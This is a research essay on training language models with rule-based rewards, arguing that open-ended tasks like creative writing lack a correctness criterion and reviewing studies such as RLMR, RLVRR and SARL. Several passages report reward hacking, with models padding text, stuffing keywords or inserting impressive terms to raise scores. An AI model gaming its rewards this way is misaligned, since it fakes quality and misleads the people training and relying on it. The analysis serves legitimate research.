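The rule that random errors only slow learning is less reliable when the training set is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new outputs and the verifier's random errors average out over time. In a fixed set, a mislabelled pair keeps its wrong label however often the model trains on it, so a long run may teach the model the errors. Selecting outputs by score, as in pairing the best-scoring output with the worst, can make this problem worse. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that training averages noisy rewards over a group, while selection takes the top-ranked output, where the candidates are closest together.

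Zhu and Kang's result probably carries over well to training on stored preference pairs. A wrong reference answer leads the verifier to the same wrong verdict there as in reinforcement learning, and it can cause the model's most common mistake to be labelled as the chosen response.

Errors that a model can trigger should do less damage at first, because the trigger can't become more common in a fixed set of outputs during training. But training on the pairs still teaches the model to produce the trigger. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are right, another five are wrong but contain "python", and the check passes all 25. Its false-positive rate is 5/80, or about 6%, and $J$ is 0.94, but "python" appears in 20% of the chosen outputs and none of the rejected ones. If the trained model then writes the outputs for a second round, more of them will contain "python", and the process starts to resemble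 reinforcement learning with very large steps.

A developer can inspect fixed pairs before training. A program can list the words and formats that are much more common in the chosen outputs than in the rejected ones. Some of these will be signs of good work, so a person has to judge a sample of the outputs that contain each one. If most of a sample is wrong, the conditional advantage is probably negative and the check needs repair. This takes far fewer correct labels than checking the whole set, but someone must be able to tell which outputs are right.

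## Why creative writing and conversation lack a correctness criterion

Inspecting a sample of outputs can reveal a faulty check if someone can tell which outputs are right. In open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or consoling a friend, often nobody can, because many very different outputs are acceptable and there is no agreed test to separate them from the rest. Shi and colleagues gave this as the reason rules work poorly for creative writing and abstract conversation. The full argument has four premises.

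1. A rule labels outputs reliably only if some property, fixed in advance, separates the acceptable outputs from the rest.
2. In open-ended tasks, acceptable outputs are so numerous and so unlike one another that nobody has found such a property.
3. A program can measure features that often accompany quality, such as length, but they track quality only among ordinary outputs.
4. Training moves the model's outputs towards whatever the rule rewards, and so away from ordinary outputs.

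If all four are true, a rule's labels lose their meaning as training proceeds, even if they were informative at the start.

### Ruling out clear failures

The first premise seems to ask too much of a rule. A rule can reject clear failures, such as an empty reply or one in a language the user can't read, without deciding which of the other outputs are good.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses partial criteria of this kind to train a model that writes small web applications. An application scores 0 if its format is invalid or its source code contains errors, and 0.1 if the source code is valid but the application would fail when run. One that passes all these checks scores between 0.2 and 1, depending on how well it meets a rubric.

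Partial criteria are useful as a minimum standard, but they can't rank two applications that both work. In Jin and colleagues' system, a language model makes that comparison by applying the rubric. Partial criteria also stop providing a signal once every output passes, as the format reward did in GRPO. This happens sooner with stories than with web applications, which can fail to run in many ways. A capable model rarely returns an empty story, so a minimum standard rules out very few.

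### An error rate needs a criterion

The verifier in the division problem wrongly rejected 0.25, an error that a better comparison would fix. Precision and recall measure how well a rule's verdicts match the intended criterion. Creative writing and conversation have no such criterion, so a verifier's error rate on them is undefined, and improving the program cannot lower it.

*Rethinking Verifiability*, an essay on checkable problems, assumes that the problem and the solution together determine whether the solution is correct. This is true of an arithmetic problem, but whether a poem is good also depends on who reads it.

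Suppose a rule passes poems that rhyme, and five of ten poems do. Anna likes four of the rhyming poems and one of the non-rhyming poems, while Ben likes one of the rhyming poems and four of the non-rhyming poems.

| | By Anna's taste | By Ben's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 80% |
| Youden's index $J$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |

According to the theory of random errors in the previous section, training on this rule would improve the poems for Anna and ruin them for Ben. If the designer decides that Anna's taste counts, the rule has a precision of 80%, and the developer can work on the remaining errors. Until someone decides whose taste counts, the rule has no defined accuracy.

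People disagree about what makes creative writing or conversation good, and sometimes no one has defined a criterion at all. A designer who asks for "a moving story" may have no standard in mind beyond expecting to recognise such a story when they read it.

### Four cases

Most open-ended tasks have some parts that a rule can settle and others that it can't.

A program can count a sonnet's lines and syllables and look up its rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary. If the user asked for fourteen lines, the program should reject a poem with fifteen. But these checks are too strict as a general test of what counts as a sonnet, because Shakespeare's Sonnet 99 has fifteen lines and his Sonnet 145 has eight syllables per line instead of ten. They also pass fourteen lines of well-rhymed nonsense, because they don't measure whether the images belong together or whether the last two lines add anything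 to the first twelve.

A program can check that a condolence letter spells the dead person's name correctly and contains no leftover placeholder such as "[name]". Whether the letter comforts anyone depends on the recipient. "She is in a better place" may console a religious widower but upset a nonreligious one, and the prompt may not indicate which he is. The criterion in this case is whether the letter helps him, but neither the prompt nor the letter contains the information needed to apply it.

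Advice on leaving a job often includes arithmetic that a program can check. If the user has £12,000 in savings and spends £2,000 a month, the money will last six months, so the program can reject a reply that gives ten. It can also compare the notice period in the reply with the one in the user's contract. But it can't determine whether the user should leave, because that depends on how much they value security. Two sensible friends might give opposite advice. The outcome doesn't settle the question either, because nobody finds out how the other choice would have gone.

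Among open-ended tasks, summarizing a report comes closest to having a correct answer, because there are few borderline cases in whether the report supports a given sentence. A program can check that every number in the summary also appears in the report. It would wrongly pass "sales fell by 12%" if the report gave that figure for costs, but a better verifier could catch this false positive. Deciding what to include is harder. An investor may want the profit forecast and a safety inspector the accident figures, so the same accurate summary can be good for one and useless for the other. Naming the reader in the prompt reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it.

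### Variety among acceptable outputs

Good stories have no known property in common that a program can test. A tragedy and a farce written for the same prompt may both succeed, for unrelated reasons. Variety alone doesn't prevent rule-based checking. Two correct programs can look completely different, and the verifiers that Zouak and colleagues used accept any valid counterexample, but in both cases the acceptable outputs share a testable property.

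The lack of a correctness criterion might also matter less in practice, because a model's own outputs may not vary much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8, where identical texts would score 1. If a model writes nearly the same thing every time, a rule might only need to distinguish a few kinds of output.

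Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what this threshold shows. Even among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. But they also found that outputs can cluster heavily around one idea. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

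This doesn't make a rule much easier to write, because the rule would still have to distinguish the good metaphors from the bad among some 600 about rivers. A rule tuned to rivers might also reject the rare metaphor that was better because it used a different image.

### Average preference as the target

A designer can create a criterion by choosing a group of readers and defining a good story as one that most of them prefer. A grader that predicts the group's preferences can then be right or wrong, so its error rate is well defined. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) does this with stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts. It compares two stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with clearly more upvotes as better.

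Matching a group's preferences is a reasonable target for many products, and it is the strongest objection to the second premise. However, a program can't work out those preferences from the text alone. Someone has to ask the readers or train a model on their answers, and then the check is no longer rule-based.

The result also depends on which group judges the stories. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote partly for social reasons. A designer who wants stories for children, or stories unlike those already popular, would need a different group or a different target.

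Averages can also hide disagreement. If every reader gives one story 3 out of 5, while half give another story 1 and half give it 5, both stories average 3. A developer who trains on the average would treat them as equally good, even though every reader rated one higher than the other.

### How far readers agree

Jiang and colleagues measured such disagreements on 50 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses. Twenty-five people judged each response and each pair, for a total of 31,250 labels. The raters often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

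Most preference datasets have few labels per item, often about three, which makes disagreement among readers hard to see. If readers are evenly divided between two responses, three chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise they will split two to one, and the dataset may record the majority's choice as the better response.

Many studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

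$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two readers who each accept half of the stories at random will agree on about half of them. If two readers who each accept half of the stories after reading them agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, gathered published figures of this kind for criteria used to judge texts, in domains that include humour, creative writing and peer review. Among the 679 criteria with a published measurement in their largest group, they classed agreement as high (0.80 or above) for 4%, moderate (0.40 to 0.79) for 43% and low (below 0.40) for 53%.

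The last figure relies heavily on one study of 48 stories, which supplied 131 of the 357 low results. Without those 131 criteria, the low share would be 41%. Most of the matches were loose, because in many studies the questions were about a whole story or joke and not the specific criterion.

People may agree more about what a text contains than about how good it is. In the humour studies that Spangher and colleagues list, trained coders agreed well on whether television scenes contained absurd humour (an agreement score of 0.82). Three comedians barely agreed on the originality of 240 jokes (0.19), and readers barely agreed on how funny short texts were (0.12). These studies used different statistics and different kinds of reader, so the comparison is rough.

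Trained readers also agree with each other more than lay readers do. When readers chose which of two passages better imitated an author's style, kappa was 0.54 to 0.58 for trained readers and 0.10 to 0.26 for lay readers. Some disagreement may therefore come from an unclear question rather than differences in taste. A developer could reduce it by giving readers a detailed guide, but their labels would then measure how well an output follows the guide.

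Raters can agree closely on writing. *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 people with writing expertise score texts by language models, with two scores per text, and reports a kappa of 0.71. Agreement may vary between studies partly because the texts differ more in some studies than in others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points, but they ranked the models differently. They also agreed less on the two creativity criteria than on the total score.

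Readers seem to agree on large differences in quality and disagree on small ones. This is a problem for preference pairs built from self-generated data, because both outputs come from the same model and prompt. They will often be close in quality, so different readers may choose different winners.

### Readers and automatic graders

LitBench measures how well graders can predict an existing group preference. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories. In each pair, the winner has clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so extra time to collect them doesn't explain its lead. The best off-the-shelf LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the winner in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a reward model agreed with professional screenwriters 68% of the time.

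These graders' results show that readers' preferences are partly predictable, although the graders are not rules. Predicting preferences between new outputs may be harder. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranked them with one of the trained reward models. They then showed 46 crowd workers the top and bottom story for each prompt. The workers preferred the top one 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time.

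The 57% and the 78% aren't directly comparable, because the first counts individual choices and the second relies on upvote totals, which combine many people's votes. Still, the gap is small for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. Either the reward model was less accurate on AI-written stories, or the stories differed little in quality.

Simple text measurements do much worse. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared seven measurements that a program can compute with 115 readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by language models. The readers rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and elaboration.

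Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't appear in a large collection of web text, correlated at only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration. A model rewarded for that feature would learn to repeat its sentence structures.

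Noisy ratings explain some of this weakness. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, so its average is a poor estimate of what readers in general would think. If the ratings of two readers have a correlation of $c$, even a perfect predictor of the average reader's opinion would have a correlation with the mean of $k$ ratings of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

With $k = 2.2$ and, for example, $c = 0.2$, this is about 0.6. The measurements therefore look worse than they are, but 0.07 is still far below what a good predictor could have achieved.

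An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did somewhat better on the human-written stories. Its rank correlation with readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity, so those scores couldn't be used to rank them. Llama 3.3 is an older model, and Tutone and colleagues did not test whether newer judges do better.

Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and LLM judges matched average human ratings less well when the responses were similar in quality or when readers disagreed about them. Part of this drop is statistical, because any grader's correlation falls when the items differ less, and an average is less certain when the ratings vary widely.

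### Features that track quality for a while

The data behind LitBench illustrate the third premise. A rule that always chose the longer story would have been right on 65.25% of the original pairs. Fein and colleagues then removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, so the same rule would do no better than guessing on the remaining pairs. The rule's accuracy depends on the collection of stories it judges, and training changes that collection.

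A defender of simple rules could reply that light filtering barely changes it. Suppose a feature and quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$. Selecting outputs by the feature then raises average quality by

$$\Delta q = r\,\Delta f,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the rise in the feature's average and both changes are in standard deviations. Keeping the half of the outputs with the highest values raises the feature's average by 0.8. With a correlation of 0.2, average quality rises by 0.16.

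This reply is correct for a single round. The selected outputs are still ordinary, the labels mean what they meant before, and the model probably improves a little. But a developer who wants a larger gain has to repeat the process or select more strictly.

Suppose the model learns to write like the selected outputs, with the same spread as before, and the developer repeats this for ten rounds. The feature's average then rises by eight standard deviations. If the feature is length, and the first stories averaged 500 words with a standard deviation of 150, the latest average 1,700. The formula predicts that quality has risen by 1.6 standard deviations, but almost none of the original stories were that long, so nobody has measured whether the correlation still holds at that length.

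Real training differs from this calculation because the spread usually shrinks and other parts of the training may hold the model back, but the direction is the same. In an extreme case, the flower-shop answer from Pyatkin and colleagues' model met every constraint by repeating five keywords. Li and colleagues describe the same danger in storytelling, where reinforcement learning can lead a model to exploit superficial patterns instead of improving its writing.

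### Wei's five conditions

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) lists five properties that make it easier to train a model on a task. The table compares a short story with a maths problem that has an answer key.

| Condition | Maths answer with a key | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes | Readers often disagree |
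| Fast: checking takes seconds | Yes | Yes for a word count, no for a reader |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes for a program, at a high cost for readers |
| Low noise: the verdict closely tracks quality | Mostly, though matching misses some right answers | No, for the features tested so far |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | No, but pass rates can be averaged over many problems | Yes for a feature, often no for readers |

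A rule that scores stories can easily be fast, scalable and continuous, but it doesn't meet the requirements of objective truth and low noise. The second failure partly follows from the first, because noise is a poor match between the rule's verdict and the story's quality, and that match can't be measured until people agree on what quality is.

Wei concludes that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this "verifier's law". As evidence, he points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Models' success on these benchmarks therefore partly reflects which benchmarks people chose to build, and provides little evidence about how fast models improve at tasks that are hard to verify.

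### Is checking easier than producing?

Wei's argument builds on the idea that many solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by a critic, attributes a strong version of this view to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has summarised it as "verification is easier than generation". In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato argue for a formal counterpart, that discovering true statements about a computer program is harder than checking statements someone has already supplied.

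Checking is often easy only because someone did the hard work beforehand. Wei calls this front-loading and gives answer keys and test suites as examples. Without the key, checking the final answer to a competition maths problem is almost as hard as solving it, according to *Rethinking Verifiability*. Front-loading works less well when the acceptable answers can't be listed. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei notes that a list of famous players would help but wouldn't cover every correct answer. Nobody could prepare a list of all the good stories for a prompt.

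Checking an answer can also be harder than producing it. Wei observes that verifying every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. The advice on leaving a job is likewise harder to check than to give.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop. One commenter replied that this rarely matters, because a customer can reject a doubtful case and ask for a clearer one. If you order a pile of sand more than six inches tall and can't tell whether it is tall enough, you can ask for a taller pile. Another answered that checking becomes hard when someone may be trying to fool the checker. Training creates a similar problem because it favours any output that the rule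 wrongly passes. Asking for a clearer case also requires knowing which direction is better, and a story's emotional effect is not a quantity like height.

People find some open-ended work easier to judge than to produce. A reader can prefer one novel to another without being able to write either, but that preference doesn't give a programmer a rule, because the reader may be unable to explain it. Even criteria that people apply consistently can be hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues had one language model label texts by a criterion and another write down the rule that seemed to explain the labels. They then tested how well that rule reproduced the first model's labels on new texts. For 65 of 1,270 criteria, the results plateaued at a low level as the models became more capable. Published studies had measured human agreement on 37 of those 65, and it was moderate or high for 28.

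Some of this difficulty came from the test material. Forty-one of the 65 criteria concerned humour, and the team tested them on short Reddit jokes, which can't show features such as a persona a comedian keeps up across many performances. The written rules reproduced the labels better on longer humorous pieces.

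## Rules used as stand-ins for quality in open-ended tasks

Researchers have trained models for writing and conversation on properties that a program can check, although there is no agreed criterion for quality in these tasks. The results range from clear damage to large improvements. Rules worked most reliably when researchers used them only to reject responses with a specific fault. When researchers also used a rule to rank the remaining responses, a small change in its design could turn an improvement into a failure.

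### A constraint check as the whole reward, and as a veto

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, compared these two uses in creative writing. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on 8,739 writing requests, using two signals separately and together. One was a check of whether the response met every constraint in the request, such as a word limit or a required phrase. A prompted language model did the checking instead of a rule-based verifier, but it also gave a pass-or-fail result. The other signal was a reward model for writing quality, which they had trained on 200,000 human comparisons.

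| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Writing reward model only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the WritingBench responses. On WriteEval, Claude 4 Opus compared each response with the answer that human experts had chosen as the best from six other models, which explains the low win rates. ComplexBench, like IFEval, tests instruction following.

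Training on the check alone didn't improve results on IFEval, though it made the model better at following combined constraints and worse at writing. Training on the writing reward model alone had the opposite effect and lengthened responses to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes a word limit hard to keep.

RLMR uses the check as a veto. It starts with the writing reward model's score for each response and subtracts a penalty $\delta$ if the response breaks a constraint. If $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group break one, the penalty is at least

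$$\delta = \frac{n(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n-k},$$

where $r_i$ are the original scores, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the responses that break a constraint, and $\gamma$ is a safety margin. Suppose three poems score 9, 8 and 2, only the poem with 8 breaks a constraint, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is 4, so the 8 becomes a 4 and the mean falls to 5. GRPO then gives that poem a negative advantage. The check has no say in which of the other two poems is better.

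A fixed average doesn't guarantee this. Suppose both signals run from 0 to 1, and one response passes the check with a writing score of 0.2 while three fail it with writing scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their averages are 0.6, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Two of the failing responses are above the group's mean of 0.4, so training would reinforce them even though they break a constraint.

People also compared the trained models' responses to 200 WriteEval prompts, with ties allowed. They preferred RLMR's response to the writing-only model's 45.5% of the time and to the fixed-average model's 33.5% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure, perhaps because it counts ties differently. These comparisons left out the model trained on the check alone, so the evidence that its writing got worse comes from LLM judges.

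A response can satisfy the constraints while the writing suffers. In one example, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the exact opening and closing sentences. The fixed-average model included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and its letter received 2 points. The writing-only model left out the required opening, but its letter was warmer and received 3.

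### Rewarding length and structure

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to write very long texts without example texts, using separate rewards for length, writing quality and structure. According to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI to generate long form text using only reinforcement learning*, the team balanced the three by averaging their advantages. Averaging advantages instead of raw rewards keeps a reward with widely spread scores from dominating the others.

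The trained model did significantly better than models fine-tuned on example texts and than leading reasoning models of the time, on two writing benchmarks and in human evaluations. This is good evidence that the combination works, but the final scores don't show how much the length and structure rewards contributed, and length was also part of the task.

In *Longwriter-Zero*, a secondhand summary of the work, Hassan reports that the model padded its texts with repetition and inserted impressive terms such as "quantum entanglement" to raise its scores. The padding is consistent with a length reward. The inserted terms probably exploited the quality reward, because a length reward does not depend on which terms the text uses.

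### Keywords from a reference text

A rule can also score a response against a good answer to the same prompt. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, GPT-4o-mini writes reference answers, lists the key points that a response should cover, and picks out keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. GPT-4o-mini also writes short Python functions that check the style of a response, including its length and formatting. During training, ordinary code computes a keyword reward and a style reward, then averages them.

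For each key point, the content reward compares the keywords in the response with those in the reference:

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}.$$

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other keywords between them. Suppose a reference text about leaving a job uses the keywords "savings", "contract", "notice" and "pension", once each and in that order.

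| Response | Share of keywords present | RLVRR content reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all four once, in the same order | 100% | 1.00 |
| Repeats the four in order five times | 100% | 0.20 |
| Uses all four once, in reverse order | 100% | 0.25 |
| Gives the same advice in other words | 0% | 0.00 |

Unlike a simple count of the keywords present, the reward penalises keyword stuffing, but it also penalises two responses that may be good. RLVRR reduces this problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point. A response containing only the four keywords would still earn the full content reward, and only the style checks could lower its score.

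The team trained several models on 10,000 prompts and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. Three of these, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, use LLM judges to grade general answers. The other two are IFEval and FollowBench.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen2.5-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
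| Fine-tuning on 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR beat a learned reward model while adding less than 1% to the running time of each training step, making it one of the strongest results for rules in open-ended tasks. The base model's score rose so much partly because the model hadn't yet learned to answer requests. The instruction-tuned 7B model's average rose from 41.0 to 46.4 with RLVRR and to 44.5 with the reward model. On MT-Bench, the closest of the five benchmarks to an ordinary conversation, that model's score rose only from 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10 with RLVRR.

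The design of the keyword rule had a large effect. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the 3B base model simply for the share of keywords present, its average was 17.8 instead of 31.1, slightly below the 18.1 from training on the style checks alone. The model had learned to write very long responses that covered more keywords. Removing the style checks lowered the average by 2.8 points, compared with 13 for removing the keyword reward.

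Some of the benefit probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, because the model learns from the keywords which facts a stronger model identified as important. Keywords suit requests for information or advice, but two good stories for the same prompt may have none in common. None of the five benchmarks is devoted to creative writing.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) tested creative tasks with BLEU as the only reward. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. On these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with a reward model and 60.4 after fine-tuning on the references. The paper concludes that matching one reference didn't hurt creativity. In the RLVRR experiments, however, BLEU did worse than fine-tuning. The two studies used different data and benchmarks, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

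In these studies, random rewards brought little or no improvement on general instructions. The gains from rules are therefore easier to trust here than in mathematics, where random rewards greatly improved some Qwen models.

### Matching the surface of human prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used code to correct side effects of a reward from an LLM judge. They had trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue published stories, and the judge scored each continuation against a rubric. The model's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human author's text gets 10, but its average sentence length doubled.

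The team then added a program that measures 12 features of a continuation, such as sentence length, number of paragraphs and punctuation, and compares each with the passage the author wrote. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the author's value. Beyond that, the score falls steadily to a fixed minimum at four standard deviations. For example, if the author's sentences average 17 words and the standard deviation is 4, a continuation that averages 13 to 21 words gets full marks for sentence length, and one that averages 27 gets a score halfway between full marks and the minimum. The program averages the 12 scores and multiplies the rubric reward by the result.

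| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
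| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code reward corrected most of the distortion in sentences, paragraphs and semicolons. It did little for question and exclamation marks, and vocabulary became slightly less varied. The rubric score didn't change, so there is no sign that the stories became better or worse.

The program's task was easier than ranking stories. It gives full marks across a wide range, so most ordinary prose gets the same score. The multiplier is at most 1, so human-like punctuation can't make up for a poor rubric score. However, the reward needs a human-written passage for every prompt, and a user's request for a new story doesn't include one.

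In a small blind test, the researchers themselves preferred the rubric-trained model's continuation to the original model's 19 times out of 20, even though the rubric-trained model was further from the human authors in average sentence length and paragraph count. Readers can evidently prefer writing that is less like human prose by these measures. The test didn't include the model trained with the code reward, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice the correction.

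### A rule that ignores the answer

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that rules can work in open-ended tasks. Its reward depends only on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and requires no reference, preference label or judge.

A program splits the reasoning into steps and groups steps with similar meanings, using a separate embedding model. Each group stands for a kind of step, such as planning or calculation. The program then draws a graph, linking two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

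$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L},$$

where $C$ measures how often two groups linked to the same group are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. Four groups in a chain have $C = 0$ and $L = 10/6$, for a reward of 0.375. Reasoning that plans, calculates, checks and then plans again forms a triangle, with $C = 1$ and $L = 1$, and earns the maximum reward of 1. The idea comes from earlier research that found such compact, well-connected graphs more often in correct reasoning.

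Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 open-ended prompts. Reinforcement learning without labels raised its score on WildBench, where an LLM judge grades answers to difficult requests from real users, from 29.91 to 40.26 with PPO and to 39.01 with GRPO. DPO on human preference labels raised the score only to 30.34. EMPO, another method without labels, rewards a model for being less uncertain, and it lowered the score slightly to 29.20.

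| WildBench category | Before training | After SARL with PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 14.72 | 30.05 | 15.33 |
| Maths | 16.35 | 27.70 | 11.35 |
| Planning | 36.23 | 45.87 | 9.64 |
| Creative writing | 51.01 | 57.05 | 6.04 |
| Information and advice | 48.71 | 53.47 | 4.76 |

The largest gains were in coding and maths, where answers are usually easier to check, so the overall score overstates the improvement in open-ended work. Still, creative writing improved by six points, which is more than one would expect from the argument against rules. Padding doesn't explain this gain, because the average response became 14% shorter.

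SARL may avoid the usual problem because the model can't raise its reward by changing the wording of its answer. It could still learn to cycle through three kinds of step without reasoning any better. The team found little sign of this in maths, since only 0.143% of the trained model's responses had a graph in which every group was linked to every other. They also had the untrained model attempt each competition problem 256 times, and picking the response with the highest reward raised accuracy from 23% to 50%. The rule therefore still favoured correct answers under strong selection. Repeating this test on stories would require independent judgements of which stories were good.

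The result also needs replication, since each training comparison used a single run. A Llama model improved from 21.93 to 24.18, much less than the Qwen models did.

### Whether the graders share the rule's preferences

An automatic grader might reward the same features as the rule, in which case a higher score wouldn't mean better writing. Wang and colleagues regraded their WildBench responses with two newer judges. SARL with PPO gained 10.35 points over the untrained model according to GPT-4o, but 4.93 according to GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.36 according to Claude Sonnet 5. With GRPO, the gain was 9.10 points according to GPT-4o and 1.82 according to Claude. The judges' scales differ slightly, so the gain hasn't necessarily halved. All three judges ranked both SARL models above the untrained one, so a quirk of GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The judges could still all favour the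 same features, such as neat organisation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automated scores don't replace human assessment.

The RLVRR results carry a similar risk, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and GPT-4.1-mini, from the same company, judged the MT-Bench answers. A rule that makes responses more like GPT-4o-mini's might raise a related judge's scores for reasons unrelated to quality. When Llama-3-70B supplied the references and rules instead, RLVRR's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, still above fine-tuning on ten times as many references from the same model. This suggests that a shared family style isn't the main cause of the gain, though it could explain part of it.

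LLM judges may also be biased towards text written by models. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write missing sections of well-written research papers, then asked the same two models to compare the results with the published sections. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and judge. When they graded against an ordinary generated rubric, the model's version won every time. These figures show a bias only if the published sections were better, which the researchers assumed. In early tests without the length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher. A rule that encourages long, thorough answers could therefore raise such a judge's scores without helping readers.

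Human readers have mostly judged models whose training included a learned measure of quality. For three such models, RLMR, LongWriter-Zero and the rubric-trained story model, the readers broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Rules supplied the whole reward in RLVRR and SARL, but the main results for both come from automatic graders. There is thus little direct evidence that readers either confirm or reject the improvements from rule-based rewards.

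Researchers have tested variety even less. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and measured how much wording they shared, where a lower score means more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, almost the same as training with a reward model (23.9) and the standard instruction-tuned model (23.7). This suggests that RLVRR doesn't lead to much more stock phrasing, but it is weaker evidence about the variety of ideas, since differently worded responses can share the same ideas.

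Test results can also depend on when in training the test is run. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained story-writing models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. An LLM judge supplied the reward, but each criterion was as narrow as many rules. Performance on the chosen criterion improved throughout the 200 training steps, while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. A developer who tested overall quality only at step 100, or who tracked only the reward, would have missed the decline.

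Simple rules can detect some of the damage that a more sophisticated reward causes. In the same study, models trained against a fixed rubric repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted non-English words into their stories. A repetition or language filter could flag many of those stories for removal.

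## Rubrics, judges and reference texts in place of rules

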